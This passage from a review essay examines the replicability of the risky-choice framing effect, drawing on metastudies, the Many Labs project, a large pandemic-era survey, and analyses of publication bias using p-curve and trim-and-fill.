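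Even complete descriptions may not give readers identical information. Sher and McKenzie argue that speakers tend to describe a thing by whichever property is higher than expected. Kühberger applies this idea to a person who says that 200 people will be saved, which implies that this is more than expected. An official who talks about survivors may also be recommending the programme. Adding the missing number does not remove such hints, because the description still uses either "saved" or "die". The 10-point gap is therefore hard to attribute to ambiguous numbers, but it could still be a reasonable response to what the wording suggests about the speaker.

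### Changing the rest of the task

Other features of the task seem to matter less. DeKay, Rubinchik and colleagues (2022), in *Accelerating Psychological Science With Metastudies*, varied many of them together in what they call a metastudy, made up of many tiny experiments drawn from a much larger set of possible ones. A meta-analysis can only compare existing studies, in which a feature such as the subject of the problem may coincide with differences in the sample or procedure. In a metastudy, the researchers choose the combinations themselves, so they can estimate each feature's causal effect.

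They ran three metastudies with 2,338 participants. One varied the subject of the problem (human lives, money, animals or crops), the stakes (from a tenth of the usual amount to ten times as much) and the chance of success (13 values). It also varied whether the chance appeared as a fraction, a percentage or words, whether the options had the same average outcome, which option came first and how the options were laid out. The framing effect persisted across almost all of these variations and, by Kühberger's account, averaged about 26 percentage points. That is close to the 22 points in the 1999 meta-analysis and DeKay's 24.

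Replacing the sure option with a slightly risky one made the effect up to twice as large, although prospect theory predicts a smaller effect in that case and fuzzy-trace theory predicts no change.

Probability also made some difference. In *Probabilities and the Risky-Choice Framing Effect* (2023), DeKay and Garge report that effects in the metastudy were smaller at extreme probabilities, such as 0.01 and 0.99, than at moderate ones. This is hard to reconcile with the French result of no effect at a 30% chance of success. Zhou and colleagues found the opposite order from the French study, with a gap of 30 points at 25% and 19 at 72%, although that difference was not significant. The disease problem, which does show a framing effect, offers a one-third chance. The French null result may therefore be specific to that money task, or it may be due to chance, as the between-subjects version compared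 groups of 24.

The effect persists across many subjects and stakes, so differences in these are unlikely to explain most of the heterogeneity in the older meta-analyses. Small changes in the information given in the options are a more likely explanation, because they can change the gap between frames by tens of percentage points. Results varied little across the Many Labs sites, which all used the same materials.

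### Age and thinking style

Differences between people explain even less. Kühberger cites a 2015 meta-analysis by Best and Charness of 18 studies with more than 3,000 participants. It found that younger adults were somewhat more willing than older ones to gamble in the gain frame, mainly when small sums of money or large numbers of lives were at stake. Age made no difference in the loss frame. *Influential Cognitive Processes on Framing Biases in Aging* reports no significant age effect on overall susceptibility to framing (p = 0.13). Older adults showed a larger effect at the highest stake, $100, but this is weak evidence because it was the only significant result among several stakes.

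Kühberger sees no consistent relationship between thinking style and susceptibility to framing, though there was reason to expect one. Psychologists often attribute framing effects to fast, intuitive thinking rather than slow, deliberate thinking. Some experiments support this, with larger effects under time pressure and smaller ones when the researchers made people deliberate. People who habitually deliberate should therefore be harder to sway. Researchers have tested this with questionnaires on how much people enjoy hard thinking, trust their intuition or consider opposing evidence, and some studies found the expected relationship. Skill with numbers had only small effects, even though it ought to help a reader see that 200 saved out of 600 means 400 dead.

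Study design may partly explain the mixed results. A between-subjects study can only compare the framing gap between people with high and low scores on a questionnaire. A within-subjects study with a single pair of problems records only whether each person switched, a crude measure that partly reflects chance. Either method could easily miss a weak relationship, but studies should have found a strong one by now.

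## Many Labs, later large studies and why the effect held up

Wording affects the results so much that combining differently worded studies is a poor way to judge how reliably any one version produces the effect. A direct replication avoids this problem by keeping the wording fixed. In the Many Labs project (Klein et al., 2014), 36 separate samples answered the same version of the disease problem.

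### One script, 36 samples

The project covered 13 effects from 12 short studies. Some were known to be reliable, while others had hardly been tested. Klein and colleagues put them all into a single script that ran in a web browser. The 6,344 participants came from 36 samples, 27 in laboratories and 9 online, and 25 of the samples were American. The organisers specified their main analyses before collecting any data. Local teams could not see the results until they had finished collecting, so no team could stop as soon as its result became significant.

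The disease problem needed few changes. The script replaced the United States with the country where the data were collected and dropped the word "Asian". Sites translated the script where necessary, and participants answered on a computer rather than on paper.

Among the 6,271 people who answered, the effect was d = 0.60, with a 99% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.67. This is about half the original effect of d = 1.13. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop, because the lower end of the original 95% interval, 0.89, is well above 0.67.

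The framing effect was significant in the predicted direction in 31 of the 36 samples (86%) and in the opposite direction in none. Sampling error alone can explain the five non-significant samples. A d of 0.60 corresponds to a correlation of 0.287, and multiplying this by the square root of the sample size gives the expected z-score. For the median sample of 103 people, that is 0.287 × √103, or about 2.9. Actual results vary around this value with a standard deviation of about 1, so about 17% of them fall below the 1.96 needed for significance. The same calculation for each of the 36 sample sizes predicts 30.6 significant results in total.

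The effect also varied no more between samples than chance would produce. Q was 37.01, against an expected 35, and I² was near zero, compared with 83% for the disease problem in the 2005 meta-analysis. The effect did not differ significantly between American and other samples (p = 0.76) or between laboratory and online ones (p = 0.29). This again suggests that materials and procedure were the main source of the older variation. Modest differences between populations remain possible, because a sample of 100 people estimates d only to within about 0.4 either way.

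### What failed in the same project

Three of the other effects shrank to little or nothing. In the flag study, participants guessed the time of day in four photographs and then answered political questions. Half of them saw an American flag in two of the photographs, and in the original study that group had given more conservative answers. In the original currency study, a faint picture of $100 bills behind a page of questions had made people more supportive of the existing social system. In the original imagined-contact study, people who spent a minute imagining an encounter with a Muslim stranger had become more willing to interact with Muslims.

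| | Original d (95% interval) | Many Labs d (99% interval) | Samples significant in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease problem | 1.13 (0.89 to 1.37) | 0.60 (0.53 to 0.67) | 86% |
| Imagined contact | 0.86 (0.14 to 1.57) | 0.13 (0.07 to 0.19) | 11% |
| Flag priming | 0.50 (0.01 to 0.99) | 0.03 (−0.04 to 0.10) | 0% |
| Currency priming | 0.80 (0.05 to 1.54) | −0.02 (−0.08 to 0.04) | 3% |

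The confidence intervals from the original studies distinguish framing from the three failed or weak effects more clearly than the effect sizes do. Judged by effect size alone, imagined contact and currency priming would have looked nearly as solid as framing before 2014. But the intervals for those two effects and for flag priming barely exclude zero, and their widths imply samples of about 30 people for imagined contact and currency priming and about 65 for flag priming. With 30 people in two groups, a difference has to reach about d = 0.75 to be significant, so a published effect of 0.80 is barely above the minimum. Tversky and Kahneman had 307 people, so they needed a d of only about 0.22, and they found one five times as large.

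An imprecise original result can still be right. In the original sunk-cost study, people were slightly more willing to attend a football game in freezing weather if they had paid for the ticket. The confidence interval for the effect included zero (−0.04 to 0.50), but the effect replicated at d = 0.27.

In Many Labs 1, 10 of the 13 effects replicated consistently. Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, repeated 28 findings with 15,305 people and found a significant effect in the original direction for only 15. The median d fell from 0.60 in the original studies to 0.15. Compared with that drop, the framing effect's loss of half its original size in Many Labs 1 is a fairly good result. Many Labs 2 also included a problem from the 1981 article, in which people decide whether to make a trip to save a fixed sum on a cheap or an expensive purchase. That problem has no risky option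 and no loss frame, so it is not a second test of the disease problem.

### The disease problem during a pandemic

The largest samples come from the COVIDiSTRESS survey, which researchers around the world ran online between March and May 2020. It asked people to imagine that their own country was preparing for an unusual disease, while most of those countries were dealing with COVID-19. Kühberger reports that Im and Chen (2022) analyzed responses from more than 100,000 people in 49 countries and found an effect of h = 0.61 (95% interval 0.57 to 0.66). Cohen's h is another measure of the difference between two percentages. If the percentages are equally far above and below 50%, an h of 0.61 means that about 65% chose the sure option under gains and 35% under losses.

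Rachev, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, analysed the same survey with stricter exclusions, which left 88,181 people in 47 countries. They had predicted a larger effect than in Many Labs, on the theory that anxiety makes people more sensitive to context, and they found d = 0.69, compared with 0.60 in Many Labs. Because the two papers on this survey share their data, they count as one replication.

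At least part of that difference probably comes from how the effect sizes were calculated. Rachev and colleagues obtained 0.69 from a log odds ratio, while the Many Labs figure of 0.60 matches a conversion from the chi-square. Converting the Many Labs result from the odds ratio instead gives about 0.65, which would cut the difference roughly in half. Within the survey, people who reported more stress or more worry about the coronavirus showed a slightly larger framing effect.

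Unlike Many Labs, the survey found clear differences between countries, with a chi-square of 314.5 where chance alone would give about 46. The standard deviation of the countries' true effects is roughly 0.13, calculated from this figure and the sample sizes. Most countries would then have a d between 0.4 and 0.95, a spread that Many Labs could easily have missed with about 100 people per site. These differences need not be cultural, since the researchers recruited through social media and the samples ranged from 97 people in Russia to 18,444 in Finland, with very different proportions of men and women.

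The survey also suggests that familiarity with the disease problem explains only a small part of why the effect is smaller than it was in 1981. The problem is now a textbook example, and people who recognised it showed a smaller effect, but only about 8% of participants said they recognised it. Even if the frame had no influence on those people, including them would lower the average effect by only about 8%, far less than half.

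Online and laboratory samples generally produce similar results. Many Labs included 1,000 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and 1,329 volunteers from the Project Implicit website. In the meta-analysis *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, 31 effects from online studies and 202 from in-person studies both averaged d = 0.50.

A framing effect can be small or absent even in a large international sample. *In COVID-19 health messaging, loss framing increases anxiety* describes a goal-framing experiment with 15,929 people in 84 countries. Some participants read that taking precautions would protect them and other people, and some read that neglecting precautions would endanger them and other people. The second message, which used loss framing, made people more anxious but had little or no effect on their attitudes to policy.

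### What p-curve can rule out

The Many Labs average is free of publication bias because Klein and colleagues reported every sample. The older studies may have been affected by it, so *A Meta-Analytic Re-Appraisal of the Framing Effect* (Steiger and Kühberger, 2018) reanalysed the 1998 data using p-curve.

P-curve analysis uses only significant results and examines how their p-values are distributed between 0 and 0.05. If there is no true effect, the p-values are spread evenly, so a fifth of them fall below 0.01. If there is an effect, they cluster near zero. With 50 people per frame, about 44% of significant results fall below 0.01 when the true d is 0.30, and about 78% when it is 0.60. In *p-Curve and Effect Size*, Simonsohn and colleagues (2014) used this pattern to estimate the effect size by finding the value that best fits the observed p-values. Because journals publish most significant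 results, the missing non-significant ones do not bias the estimate.

Steiger and Kühberger's correction raised the 1998 average from 0.31 to 0.52. They also found an average of 0.56 for experiments published in 2016, noted that both figures were close to the 0.60 found by Many Labs, and concluded: "No replicability crisis there." Kühberger later wrote that the upward correction "implies no publication bias in framing research."

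That inference does not follow, because 0.31 is the average for all the studies and 0.52 is the average for only those with significant results. Van Aert, Wicherts and van Assen (2016) give a simple example in *Conducting Meta-Analyses Based on p Values*. Suppose half of all studies investigate a true effect of 0 and half a true effect of 1, all with huge samples. Every study of the real effect is significant, but only 5% of the others are. The average true effect is 0.5, but p-curve gives (0.05 × 0 + 1 × 1)/1.05, or 0.952. Replication Index's *Assumption Checking Prevents Assumption Hacking in Multiverse Meta-Analyses* (2025) likewise warns that variation in effects alone can make p-curve disagree with methods that estimate the average of all studies.

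Steiger and Kühberger found that average framing effects ranged from 0.16 to 0.91 across different versions of the task. When effects vary this much, p-curve can give an estimate above the published average even if publication bias is severe. Suppose that 40% of framing experiments have a true effect of 0.55 and the other 60% have none, so that the true average is 0.22. Each experiment has 50 people per frame, and half of all non-significant results stay unpublished. The published studies would then average 0.31, and the true effects behind the significant positive results would average 0.52. Steiger and Kühberger reported the same two figures, yet in this invented literature publication bias has inflated the average by 40%.

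The reanalysis does support the weaker conclusion that the significant framing results are mostly real. Van Aert and colleagues applied the same method to 25 published studies of whether holding something heavy makes people judge things to be more important. The average d was 0.57, about the same as for framing, and 23 of the studies were significant. But their p-values were spread so evenly below 0.05 that p-curve gave an estimate slightly below zero, whereas the framing studies passed the same test.

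### The evidence from moral judgments

The meta-analysis of moral judgments contradicts Kühberger's inference, since its average effect of 0.50 fell to 0.22 after correction. This result bears directly on the framing effect because 85% of the 243 effects came from the disease problem (116 from the original version and 91 from modified ones).

There were several signs of publication bias. Small studies reported larger effects than big ones, and results clustered noticeably at the p = 0.05 boundary. The researchers corrected for this with trim-and-fill, which added 93 hypothetical missing studies so that small studies scattered evenly on both sides of the average.

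But the corrected figure is probably too low for the disease problem. Before correction, effects from the unmodified problem averaged 0.55. If the true value were close to 0.22, Many Labs would not have found 0.60 in samples not selected by result. Trim-and-fill assumes that an uneven scatter comes from missing studies, but small experiments may find larger effects for other reasons, such as different procedures. The I² of 80% is consistent with substantial differences of this kind. Most plausibly, journals and researchers did favour significant framing results, but the standard disease problem still produces a substantial effect.

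### Why this effect survived

The framing effect was easier to replicate because the true effect is large. At d = 0.60, an experiment with 50 people per frame detects it more than 80% of the time, so researchers could reproduce it with ordinary samples and without questionable research practices. The precision of the original estimate mattered more than its size, as the comparison with currency priming shows.

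The simplicity of the materials also helped, but mainly because the manipulation was part of the question. Eight of the 13 Many Labs effects came from changing the questions themselves, such as their wording, order or answer options, and all eight replicated. Participants have to read the frame to answer the disease problem, but they can easily overlook a flag in the corner of a photograph, which would also have to influence their answers to unrelated questions about abortion or gun control. Simple text is not enough, since the imagined-contact task and the pandemic health messages also consisted of a few sentences. This explanation fits the results well, but it rests on 13 effects that the organisers did not choose at random.

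Researchers had also tested framing repeatedly long before 2014. Piñon and Gambara found 72 disease-problem effects in seven years of publications, whereas the flag and currency studies dated from 2011 and 2013. Over decades, researchers stop using demonstrations that other laboratories can't reproduce. However, a long list of published successes is only weak evidence that an effect is real, as the 25 studies of weight and importance show. The evidence for framing is stronger because its significant p-values cluster near zero and large samples eventually confirmed the effect.

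Finally, the replicators chose the best-known version of the task, the disease problem, because they wanted short studies with two conditions that worked online. Their result is therefore good evidence about that problem but much weaker evidence about risky-choice framing in general. If they had used DeKay's complete descriptions, which more than halved the effect, most of the laboratories would have reported that the effect failed to replicate, although the combined data would still have shown it.
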